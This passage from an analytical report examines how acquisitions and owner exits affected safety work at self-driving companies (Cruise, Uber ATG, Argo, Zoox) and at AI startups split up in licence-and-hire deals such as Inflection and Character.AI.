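The fines were small. Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000, then $112,500, to settle a case over information it had left out. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Later that year, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also admitted that it had filed a false report, which goes further than Quinn Emanuel's findings, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

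These three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million to $12 million that Cruise paid the injured woman. Both amounts were small compared with the $10 billion GM had invested. The suspension cost far more because it stopped the business. A regulator's power to keep a product off the market can therefore give a large owner a stronger reason to be careful than fines or lawsuits do, though GM did not act on it in time.

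In December 2023, nine people, including key leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams, left Cruise over its response to the crash. Cruise also laid off 24 percent of its staff, about 900 people. The layoffs made it harder to find out what had happened. Soon after the crash, two operators who had monitored the car remotely told a colleague what they had noticed, but Quinn Emanuel did not learn about the operators until after the layoffs, and then one refused an interview and the other did not respond.

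GM now took the close control it had previously avoided. Its head of legal affairs became one of Cruise's two presidents, and GM's president interviewed Steve Kenner, a former head of automotive safety at Ford, for the new job of chief safety officer. Kenner could veto any expansion, even of cars with human drivers, and spoke almost daily with GM's head of product safety. Cruise stopped paying employees in shares, which removed their direct stake in rapid growth. GM also cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion.

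These changes resemble what the transfer claim predicts, but they came more than seven years after the purchase and did not last long. In December 2024, GM stopped funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Cruise never returned to large-scale driverless service, so it's impossible to know whether Kenner's system would have prevented another serious accident.

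### What passed to GM's driver-assistance work

GM planned to combine Cruise's technical teams with its own, which already produced Super Cruise, a system that steers on some roads while the driver watches. In February 2025, Cruise cut about half of its remaining staff. Kenner, who had the power to veto a launch, was among the executives who left and did not move to GM's program.

GM said in October 2025 that its future driver-assistance systems would use Cruise's simulation software and AI models trained on Cruise's five million driverless miles. Records of real driving are especially valuable for safety because a new team could not easily recreate them. But a simulator tests only the situations its engineers think to include, and Cruise had run billions of simulated miles without correcting the fault that led one of its cars to drag a pedestrian.

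GM plans to introduce "eyes-off" highway driving, in which drivers can stop watching the road, on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028. Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 GM said it would extend the feature to its pickup trucks and other large SUVs, but gave no date. Some industry executives believe that passing control between car and driver raises difficult questions of safety and liability. *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026) reports that GM's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, expects the company's personal cars eventually to be able to work as robotaxis.

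Seattle DJC's *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (2026) describes simulation as part of the new program too. Self-driving developers commonly use simulation, so that alone does not show that Cruise's safety methods survived. It is also unclear how many of Cruise's safety engineers moved to GM, or whether anyone there now has a veto like Kenner's. GM's chain of responsibility is simpler this time, because it is developing the system in-house and will sell it under its own brands.

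### Why GM's ownership did not prevent the failures

One explanation is that GM exercised too little control. It left legal and regulatory matters to Cruise, whose leaders handled them badly, and Cruise's reporting improved when GM became involved. If a GM lawyer had reviewed every crash report, that would probably have prevented the omissions in the second one, if not the first. It is less clear that closer control would have prevented the crash. GM's product safety staff understood cars, but they may have known no more than Cruise's engineers about how driverless software would respond to a person trapped under the car.

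GM also can't plausibly blame a general lack of information. Its executives sat on Cruise's board, received reports of major incidents and met Cruise's leaders regularly. GM had owned Cruise for seven years, whereas a buyer may have only a few weeks to inspect a company. If GM missed warning signs, it more likely failed to ask the right questions or did not want to slow Cruise down.

A second explanation is that GM's plans pushed Cruise to grow too fast. One former employee told Mathews, "GM expects us to produce. We have to get on the road." Barra had promoted Cruise as an important part of GM's future, and the value of employees' shares depended on expansion. Vogt replaced Ammann and public rides followed within two months, which also fits this explanation.

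The evidence for such pressure is thinner than the evidence for weak control. It consists mainly of a few anonymous recollections and the order of events, and nothing published shows that GM set the $150 million revenue goal or overruled a safety objection. The same employee also mentioned competition from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which Cruise would have faced under any owner. An independent Cruise might have been under more pressure, since it would have had to keep persuading investors to fund its losses. GM's money could have given Cruise more time for testing, but Cruise's growth plans left little room for that.

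The third explanation, which Quinn Emanuel favors, is that Cruise's leaders made mistakes they might have made under any owner. Vogt and West personally decided to keep the fleet running and close the war room, and Cruise's managers chose to play the video without describing what it showed. This explains the events of October 3 well, but it does not clear GM of responsibility. Cruise's board, which GM controlled, had replaced Ammann with Vogt less than two years earlier, and it let Vogt decide how fast Cruise expanded and how it dealt with regulators.

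Weak oversight by GM and poor decisions by Cruise's leaders therefore explain the failures better together than either does alone. Growth pressure from GM may have contributed, and GM's internal messages about Cruise's targets would be the best evidence of how much. This single case suggests that a rich and experienced owner may not change a startup's safety practices much unless it gives somebody the authority to delay a launch, which GM did only after the crash.

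## Uber's self-driving unit and Argo AI: safety work when the owner leaves

When GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, it kept the company's software, data and some of its engineers. By contrast, Uber sold its self-driving unit to a startup in January 2021, while the unit was still rebuilding its safety organisation after a fatal crash. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their self-driving developer, Argo AI, in 2022, and it closed. The Uber and Argo cases offer some evidence on whether safety work can continue after the owner funding it leaves.

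### What Uber paid for Otto

In August 2016, Uber bought Otto, a self-driving truck startup that was barely six months old and had only a couple of prototypes on the road. Fortune's *Uber’s $680 Million Gut-Punch to Google* (2016) put the price, including earn-outs, at 1 percent of Uber's valuation, citing Otto's co-founder Lior Ron.

Uber paid very little of Otto's price in cash. IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap* quotes sworn testimony from Cameron Poetzscher, Uber's vice president of corporate development, that Uber paid $100,000 in cash and promised about 12 million shares, "contingent on meeting milestones." IEEE Spectrum presumes that each of Otto's 90-plus employees received $100,000, which would bring the cash to around $10 million. The shares amounted to about 0.8 percent of Uber and were worth roughly $566 million at the time.

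The quoted testimony does not identify the milestones, so their effect on safety is unknown. Deadlines for putting trucks on the road would have discouraged extra testing, while payments for passing agreed tests could have encouraged it.

Uber mainly wanted Otto's engineers, including co-founder Anthony Levandowski, who had helped start the Google program that became Waymo. Uber and Otto hired a forensic firm, Stroz Friedberg, to find out whether Otto's founders had taken anything from Google. The firm found that Levandowski had kept confidential Google files. Before the final report arrived, Uber had signed the purchase agreement and promised to protect the founders against some of Google's possible claims. It went ahead with the deal after receiving the report. The inspection concerned trade secrets rather than safety, but it shows that a buyer may uncover a serious problem and still accept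 the risk.

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. Uber fired Levandowski that May for not cooperating with its investigation, and said in court that none of his 5.31 million shares had vested, so he did not yet fully own any of them. According to Fortune (2017), Waymo's lawyers said the shares began vesting the day after he left Waymo. Both statements could be true if the vesting period had started but he had not yet met the conditions for receiving any shares.

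Fortune (2018) reports that Uber settled the case by giving Waymo 0.34 percent of its equity, worth about $245 million. The shares Levandowski lost were about 0.35 percent of Uber's equity, so they almost exactly offset the settlement, though not the legal fees or the delay to Uber's research. An ordinary escrow of 10 percent would have covered much less. A buyer could use unvested shares in the same way to recover the cost of a safety failure, if it discovered the failure in time and the contract made the founders forfeit their shares.

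Uber's purchase of Otto can't by itself explain the later failures of Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). Uber set up ATG in 2015, the year before it bought Otto. Levandowski oversaw Uber's self-driving work after the purchase, so he may have influenced how ATG treated safety. But he had been gone for several months when ATG decided to test its cars with one person on board instead of two.

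### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of ATG's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that ATG had fitted with its own self-driving system. A vehicle operator employed by ATG sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. ATG also had not designed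 the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although it trained its operators to watch for them and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. ATG had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

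The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed ATG's poor risk assessment, ATG's weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

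Distraction was predictable because people who monitor a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, an effect researchers call automation complacency. ATG had cameras facing its operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But managers checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that they had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

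Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events on a laptop. ATG gave that task to the driver after installing a tablet that simplified it. The company told the NTSB that the change allowed it to increase the number of test cars. The change also meant that the driver no longer had a colleague in the car who might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian.

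ATG had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing, and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations carried out the duties of a safety manager, so the same person was responsible for running the tests and judging their risks. ATG also applied its safety rules inconsistently. For example, it had a drug-testing policy but did not test this operator when it hired her or after the crash.

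### Why Volvo's automatic braking was off

The Volvo came with its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking automatically. ATG's design switched this system off whenever ATG's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and because the car's brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

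Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results may be somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in showing that its system worked. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reconstructed the crash with a dummy and a standard car of the same model. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

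The NTSB accepted that ATG had switched off Volvo's automatic braking because of technical difficulties, but criticized ATG for not fully replacing it. ATG's own system braked less hard in an emergency than Volvo's, and did not brake hard if doing so would only soften a collision rather than prevent it.

ATG solved both technical problems before it resumed testing, nine months after the crash that killed a woman. It changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking commands should take priority. The retrofit may have been cheap, since ATG completed it alongside many other changes.

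ATG's failures are weak evidence for the discouragement claim, because ATG belonged to a large company and had no independent founders preparing to sell it. Uber itself was a private, venture-backed company until it listed its shares in May 2019. Investors' hopes for that listing might have increased the pressure to show progress, but the NTSB did not investigate this. As with Cruise, it is clearer that having a large owner with plenty of money did not ensure good safety management.

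### What ATG changed

ATG stopped road testing the day after the crash and commissioned both an internal and an external review. It had made substantial changes by the time it resumed testing in December 2018:

| | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in each test car | One | Two |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Volvo's automatic braking | Off when ATG's system was driving | On |
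| Pedestrians outside crosswalks | Software did not expect them to cross | Software could predict that they would cross |
| Checks on operators' attention | Infrequent review of videos | A camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Separate safety department |

The new department was independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. Its leader had extensive experience in safety management, and ATG hired someone from aviation safety to run its operational safety team. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. ATG also ran a simulation in which its revised software recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

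ATG then began to build a full safety management system, and told the NTSB in May 2019 that it expected the work to take four to five years. Getting a thousand people to follow new procedures consistently takes much longer than hiring a second operator or changing a radar frequency. A startup that left this work to its acquirer could therefore be exposed for years after the sale, even if the acquirer started immediately.

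It is hard to know how well the reforms worked. As late as November 2019, ATG was testing its cars only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. A clean record there would be little evidence of how the cars would have performed at 45 miles per hour in a city.

NTSB (2019) also recommended that NHTSA, the federal auto safety agency, require developers to submit safety assessments of their road testing, which were voluntary at the time, and that the agency evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the plan before the state granted a permit. Reviews like these would also help a buyer learn what a regulator thought of a startup's safety work before making an offer.

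### The sale to Aurora

In December 2020, before ATG's safety management system was due to be finished, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, a self-driving startup founded in 2017. ATG was expensive to run. Figures in Aurora (2021), the buyer's annual report, imply that combining the two businesses would have added about $820 million to Aurora's 2020 loss, after accounting adjustments.

The sale was unusual because the seller also put money into the buyer. According to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), Uber would give Aurora ATG and $400 million in return for a stake of about 26 percent. Uber, ATG's other investors and the employees who moved to Aurora would together hold about 40 percent. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reports that the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion.

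Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) puts ATG's value at around $4 billion, 45 percent less than the year before. Toyota, Denso and SoftBank had together invested $1 billion in ATG at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise (2020), the law firm that represented Toyota. They invested after the Tempe crash, so the crash alone can't explain the later fall in value. ATG might have been worth more without the crash, but investors were evidently willing to invest at a high valuation after a widely publicized safety failure.

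Aurora's accounts give a much lower price of $1.92 billion, all in shares. Much of the difference probably comes from how Aurora valued those shares. It based the value of its preferred stock on what investors were paying at the time, but had an outside expert value the common stock, which made up most of the shares it issued for ATG, using a pricing model. ATG also brought about $311 million in cash, so Aurora paid roughly $1.6 billion for everything else.

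More than half of the $1.92 billion was goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to particular assets. Aurora attributed it mainly to ATG's workforce. Another $546 million was for ATG's unfinished technology, which Aurora valued at what it would have cost to recreate. Aurora did not report a separate value for test records or safety procedures. It may well have valued them, but a founder could not tell from these figures how much a good safety organisation had added to the price.

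Uber's stake gave it a continuing interest in the safety of what it had sold. In the founder's example, there is a 40 percent chance that a buyer purchases the company without noticing the missing safety work, which then costs the buyer an average of $4 million. A founder who owned 26 percent of the buyer would bear about $1 million of that. This would add roughly $0.4 million to the $1.28 million saved by doing the work, for a total of about $1.7 million, still less than the $2 million the work costs.

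### How much of ATG's safety work moved

Smart Cities Dive (2020) cites a *Wired* report that ATG's 1,200 employees would join Aurora, tripling its workforce. Some probably did not join, because Aurora's accounts include nearly $8 million for severance payments by ATG's former parent. ATG's head of safety, the former federal auto safety official Nat Beuse, took a similar role at Aurora.

Aurora also appears to have adopted part of ATG's method. In 2018, ATG published a safety report built around five principles, under which a self-driving car should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. In August 2021, seven months after buying ATG, Aurora published a framework for its safety case that used the same five principles. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. For example, the developer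 of a self-driving vehicle has to explain why it will be safe if a sensor fails, and support the explanation with test results.

The shared principles are good evidence that ideas and people carried over to Aurora, but weaker evidence that ATG's daily practices did, because two companies can use the same five headings and require very different amounts of testing under each. ATG was also less than two years into building its safety management system, which it had expected to take four or five years, so Aurora acquired an unfinished system and had to combine it with its own procedures.

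When Aurora announced the purchase, it praised ATG's "strong safety culture." Thirteen months earlier, the NTSB had described ATG's safety culture at the time of the crash as inadequate. ATG had changed a great deal since the crash, but Aurora also had reason to speak well of a company it was buying. Aurora was well placed to judge, though, because its co-founder Drew Bagnell had worked at ATG.

Aurora was in some ways a better owner for this safety work than Uber. Self-driving was its whole business, so a fatal crash could have destroyed the company, whereas Uber would still have had its ride-hailing and food delivery services. But Aurora had much less money than a company like GM and needed to keep raising more.

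### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora launched driverless commercial trucking in 2025, more than four years after it bought ATG. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that its trucks passed 250,000 driverless miles in January 2026. Some of those trips had an observer in the cab at a partner's request. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says that a new fleet of trucks would run without an observer, and Aurora had put that fleet on the road by July.

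In July, Aurora (2026) reported "hundreds of thousands of driverless miles with zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions." Aurora itself judged whether its self-driving system, the Aurora Driver, was to blame, and the claim excludes any collisions it blamed on someone else.

Even if the judgment is right, the record is short. If Aurora's trucks had covered 500,000 miles without causing a collision, they could still cause as many as one every 170,000 miles or so in the long run, at the 95 percent confidence level. Large trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash about once every 60 million miles. To show with the same confidence that its trucks have a lower rate, Aurora would need to drive about 180 million miles without a fatal crash.

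Aurora is expanding quickly. It planned to operate 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that it expects revenue in 2027 to be 150 percent higher than in late 2026. Cruise's worst accident also came during a rapid expansion. Aurora's safety case will face a harder test as the trucks take on more routes and customers want them sooner.

ATG's influence on this record can't be isolated, because Aurora had its own engineers and safety staff before the purchase and developed its trucks for several years afterward. Highway trucking is also a different task from driving a car through a city at night. The case shows that a sale can keep a safety team at work when its owner no longer wants to pay for it. But this probably happened because Aurora wanted ATG's people, and a buyer that wanted only the technology might not have kept them.

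### The closure of Argo AI

Argo AI's owners did not find a buyer for the company. Bryan Salesky, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, and Peter Rander, who had worked at ATG, founded Argo in Pittsburgh in 2016. Ford announced in February 2017 that it would invest $1 billion over five years. In 2019, Volkswagen agreed to contribute $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving subsidiary, which the companies valued at $1.6 billion, for a total of $2.6 billion. Volkswagen also agreed to buy $500 million of Argo's shares from Ford.

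Ford and Volkswagen then held equal stakes and together owned most of Argo. Employees also held shares, so they could still hope to profit from a later sale or public listing. Sharing the cost reduced what each carmaker paid, but if one withdrew, the other would have to pay much more or find a replacement.

In October 2022, Ford said Argo had been unable to attract new investors, and Argo shut down. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, thought profitable driverless cars were still a long way off, and Ford moved its spending to driver-assistance systems it could sell sooner. Volkswagen also stopped investing in Argo and continued its self-driving work with another supplier, Mobileye.

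Ford wrote down its investment in Argo by $2.7 billion. This was much more than the $1 billion it had promised in 2017, mainly because Ford had recorded a large paper gain in 2020 when Volkswagen's investment raised Argo's valuation. The write-down is therefore a poor measure of the cash Ford lost, and an even poorer measure of what Argo spent on safety.

Argo closed because its owners had lost confidence in the business and nobody else wanted to pay for it, not because of a serious accident. Only five months earlier, it had begun running driverless cars in Miami and Austin with its own employees as passengers. Its good safety record did not save it, which is a problem for the view that safety work pays for itself at an exit. Evidence that a product is safe may raise the price an interested buyer will pay, but it is worth little if nobody wants the product.

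### What Ford kept

In March 2023, Ford set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, to develop driver-assistance technology and staffed it with about 550 former Argo employees, roughly a quarter of Argo's workforce. Ford listed systems engineering and test operations among the team's skills, so some of the people who had tested Argo's cars probably moved to Latitude. It is unclear how many had worked specifically on safety, or whether Latitude took over Argo's simulator, incident records and launch-approval procedures.

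Salesky and Rander took their experience to Stack AV, a self-driving truck company they founded in 2023. When a company closes, its engineers can reuse what they learned, but they may end up at several companies, none of which has the full set of records or the people who know how to interpret them.

Some of Argo's methods also had to change to suit Ford's purpose. Argo had aimed to build a car that needed no driver, so the car had to handle every emergency itself. Ford's existing system, BlueCruise, steers, accelerates and brakes on approved highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver has to keep watching the road. BlueCruise drivers are in much the same position as ATG's test operators, except that they are customers who haven't had weeks of training. Safety depends heavily on keeping their attention on the road.

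### Federal findings on BlueCruise

Two fatal nighttime crashes in early 2024 involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise. In February, one hit a stationary car on a highway in San Antonio and killed its driver. In March, another hit stationary vehicles in Philadelphia and killed two people. The NTSB began investigating both crashes, and NHTSA opened a defect investigation in April.

NHTSA expanded its investigation in January 2025 to a more detailed analysis of about 129,000 cars, after finding that BlueCruise had limited ability to detect stationary vehicles in some conditions, including poor lighting. To reduce false alarms, Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects detected at long range when the car was traveling at 62 miles per hour or more.

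ATG had made a similar tradeoff when it delayed braking for one second. A system that brakes for every possible obstacle can cause crashes, so some filtering is reasonable. But the system then depends on a person to handle the obstacles it filters out, which is dangerous if that person has stopped watching.

These findings do not show that Argo's closure made BlueCruise less safe. Ford introduced BlueCruise in 2021, before Argo closed, and NHTSA did not attribute the problem to Latitude or to the loss of Argo's staff. The findings also do not show that Argo's safety expertise was wasted, since Latitude was less than a year old when the first of the crashes happened. To judge what Ford gained from Argo, researchers would need to know which features Latitude worked on and compare crash rates before and after its changes.

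### Zoox under Amazon

Amazon bought the robotaxi developer Zoox in 2020 for reportedly about $1.2 billion, well below the $3.2 billion at which investors had valued it two years earlier. Zoox was designing its own vehicle, with no steering wheel or pedals, and needed much more money to finish it. Amazon kept funding the work, and Zoox opened rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, more than five years after the purchase.

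Amazon's patience gave Zoox time for testing that an independent startup might not have been able to afford. But GM also funded Cruise for years, and Cruise still expanded too fast. Zoox's long wait before launch may equally reflect caution or the difficulty of building a new kind of vehicle. Amazon does not publish how much of its spending on Zoox goes to safety.

Zoox issued several software recalls in 2025, including one after a driverless Zoox vehicle and a car collided in Las Vegas in April. Zoox paused its driverless operations while it investigated, then updated the software. ATG and Cruise also corrected faults, but only after crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Zoox's quick response may reflect better safety management, or the company may have been lucky to learn from a minor collision.

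### How much four companies can show

Cruise, ATG, Argo and Zoox had different owners, but they also worked in different cities, launched at different times and relied on different technology. With only four companies, no statistical method could separate the effect of ownership from these other differences. They were also far larger than most AI startups, and they were developing vehicles that can obviously kill people and that regulators can order off the road. The owner of a ten-person company that makes a coding agent faces much less scrutiny.

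The evidence about the two companies is also uneven. The public knows that Uber's ATG had no safety division because a federal agency spent 20 months investigating a crash that killed a woman. Nobody has published a comparable investigation of Argo, which may have had better safety management or may have avoided a crash that would have exposed its weaknesses.

Over a few million miles, luck greatly affects whether a self-driving company has a fatal accident. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A developer whose cars were five times as dangerous would have about a 74 percent chance of driving 5 million miles without a death. An acquirer or researcher who ranked companies by their fatal accidents could therefore easily mistake a careless company for a careful one. Records of how each company made safety decisions, such as who could stop a test and how often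 they did, would be much more informative, but companies rarely publish them unless an investigator asks.

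## AI deals that hire the team and license the technology

Uber sold its whole self-driving unit to Aurora, so much of the safety staff moved with the technology they knew. Since 2024, large technology companies have often split up AI startups instead. In these licence-and-hire deals, also called reverse acquihires, they hire the startup's leaders and license its technology, while the startup keeps its products, customers and any legal claims against it.

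### Who moves and who gets paid

Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, was the model for later deals. According to the law professors Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, Inflection's founders quit and immediately joined Microsoft, and most of Inflection's 70 employees followed. Microsoft paid $620 million for a licence to Inflection's AI models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, who had valued the company at $4 billion.

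The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can license the same technology to others, though few may want it. In a letter about Nvidia's deal with the chip startup Groq, two senators wrote that a licence is worth much less to other companies once the key engineers have left (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

According to *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026), investors and selected staff get paid first in these deals, and the remaining employees usually miss out. This could affect safety work long before a deal. A large company probably wants the people who can train its next model more than those who monitor the startup's existing product, so ambitious engineers have a reason to avoid monitoring work.

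| Startup | Date | Large company | Reported sum | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft | $650 million | A smaller company with new leaders |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon | About $25 million for the licence, plus hiring bonuses | About a third of the staff, under new leaders |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google | $2.7 billion | The chatbot app, under new leaders |
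| Scale AI | June 2025 | Meta | $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake | The data business, without its largest customer |
| Windsurf | July 2025 | Google | $2.4 billion | The coding product and remaining staff, soon sold to Cognition |
| Groq | December 2025 | Nvidia | $17 billion to $20 billion | The cloud service, led by the former finance chief |
| Contextual AI | May 2026 | Google | About $100 million | A company without its chief executive and over 20 researchers |
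| Poolside | August 2026 | Nvidia | $6 billion for the licence, plus a $1 billion investment | The three founders and the staff who did not move |

The sum for Adept is the least certain because it comes from a jobs site, Fast AI Jobs' *The Acqui-Hire Map* (2026). The deals with Scale AI and Poolside are the most unusual. Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. Google and OpenAI then stopped buying data from Scale AI because they feared Meta would learn their secrets. Nvidia offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff, but the founders are staying at Poolside, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Poolside told investors the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acquihire.

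### Why buyers avoid an ordinary purchase

Companies planning a merger above a certain value must notify the US antitrust authorities and wait for a review before closing. The 2026 threshold is $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Broughman and colleagues count only three challenges to startup acquisitions from 2012 to 2019, but 14 from 2020 to 2023. They argue that the increase made ordinary acquisitions slow and risky, so startups and buyers invented deals that did not look like mergers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also blames the Biden administration's enforcement for these deals, according to Asianet Newsable.

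Stricter antitrust enforcement probably explains why licence-and-hire deals began better than why they continue. Google's purchase of the security company Wiz passed its antitrust review under the second Trump administration, yet the largest licence-and-hire deals came in the same period. An ordinary purchase of Contextual AI at $100 million would have been too small to require antitrust notification. Buyers may also like these deals because they are fast, let them choose which employees to take, and leave the startup's liabilities with the startup.

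### Where US and European authorities stand

Whether US rules cover a deal depends on what it achieves as well as what the parties call it. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) cites a rule against structuring a transaction to avoid reporting it. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was beginning to check whether AI acquihires broke this rule, though no single rule could define which ones companies must report. In March, the agency's top antitrust official said such deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026). In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting the deals before they close but was still studying whether its existing powers were sufficient.

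The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid review. The companies did not file it for review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*. Nvidia calls the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed," in a statement quoted in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The case may be hard to prove, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, because the test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence transfers no control. The department could seek a fine but probably would not undo the deal.

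European authorities have been more willing to call these deals mergers, but have not blocked one. The UK's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger, as Benkert and colleagues note, and then cleared it. The European Commission also considered it a merger in 2024, but dropped the case when the countries that had asked for a review withdrew their requests. Olivier Guersent, then the Commission's top competition official, argued that merger reviews should treat a workforce as an asset, according to PYMNTS. The Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would tighten the rules for dominant buyers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026). The changes would affect licence-and-hire deals only if the Commission has the power to review them.

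Antitrust officials examine competition, so a review would not normally include a safety test of the startup's product. Broughman and colleagues worry more about secrecy. Investors, short sellers and securities lawyers scrutinize a startup that lists its shares or joins a listed company, but one that loses its team in a private deal can go on serving the public without that scrutiny.

### Hiring a team to keep it from a rival

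Benkert and colleagues offer another explanation for acquihires. In their model, either of two rival companies can buy a startup that operates in a different market, so neither would buy it to remove a competitor. Each company knows whether the startup's engineers are a good match for it, but not whether they are a good match for its rival. One company can make an offer before the other.

Suppose two rival companies each earn 100 and a startup earns 10, so the startup's owner will accept an offer of 10. A well-matched company would earn 130 with the team, before paying for it, and its rival's profit would fall to 80. A poorly matched company would earn 105, and its rival would earn 98.

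A poorly matched company that buys the team keeps 95 after paying for it, less than the 100 it earns now. But if it doesn't buy the team, and there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is a good match, it will earn only 90 on average (half of 80 plus half of 100). It therefore buys a team that adds 5 to its profits and would have earned 10 by staying independent. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. With these numbers, hoarding happens whenever the chance of a well-matched rival is above 25 percent.

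Banning acquihires would not always help consumers, and would help most when good matches are neither rare nor very common. When they are very common, most deals put engineers where they are most useful, and when they are rare, poorly matched companies don't hoard. The model also predicts less hoarding when the companies bid at the same time or the startup can bargain for a high price, which may be the case for the most famous AI teams.

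This model concerns how well companies use talent, not safety. It leaves out accidents, testing and products that keep running after the engineers leave. In the model, though, a large company may pay for a team even when it has little use for what the team knows.

### The product that stays behind

An ordinary buyer that notices missing safety work deducts the repair cost from the price. After a licence-and-hire deal, the startup still owns the product, so the large company has nothing to repair. If every likely buyer in the founder's example preferred this form, the savings from doing $2 million of safety work would fall from $1.28 million to $0.08 million. A buyer that plans to use the licensed model in its own products has more reason to care about missing safety work, because it would inherit the model's faults.

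The startup has to run its product without many of the people who built it. If the product is a chatbot that starts to give dangerous answers, the engineers who know how it learned to give them may be working on something else at the company that hired them. They may also fix the fault in the licensed copy but not in the original, unless the contract requires their new employer to share its fixes.

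A second sale can follow quickly, leaving even less time for an inspection than an ordinary sale does. Cognition, another coding startup, agreed to buy what was left of Windsurf after what the interim chief executive called a 72-hour roller coaster, according to AIwire (2025).

If the startup has passed most of its licence fee to investors, it may have little money left to compensate people harmed by its old product. The large company can argue that it has no successor liability because it never bought the business. Google made a similar argument after its deal with Character.AI.

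### Character.AI before the Google deal

The fullest public record of Character.AI's history comes from a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out her allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage of the case.

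Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas helped develop the language model LaMDA at Google. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The two engineers left that November to start Character.AI and released their chatbots about a year later.

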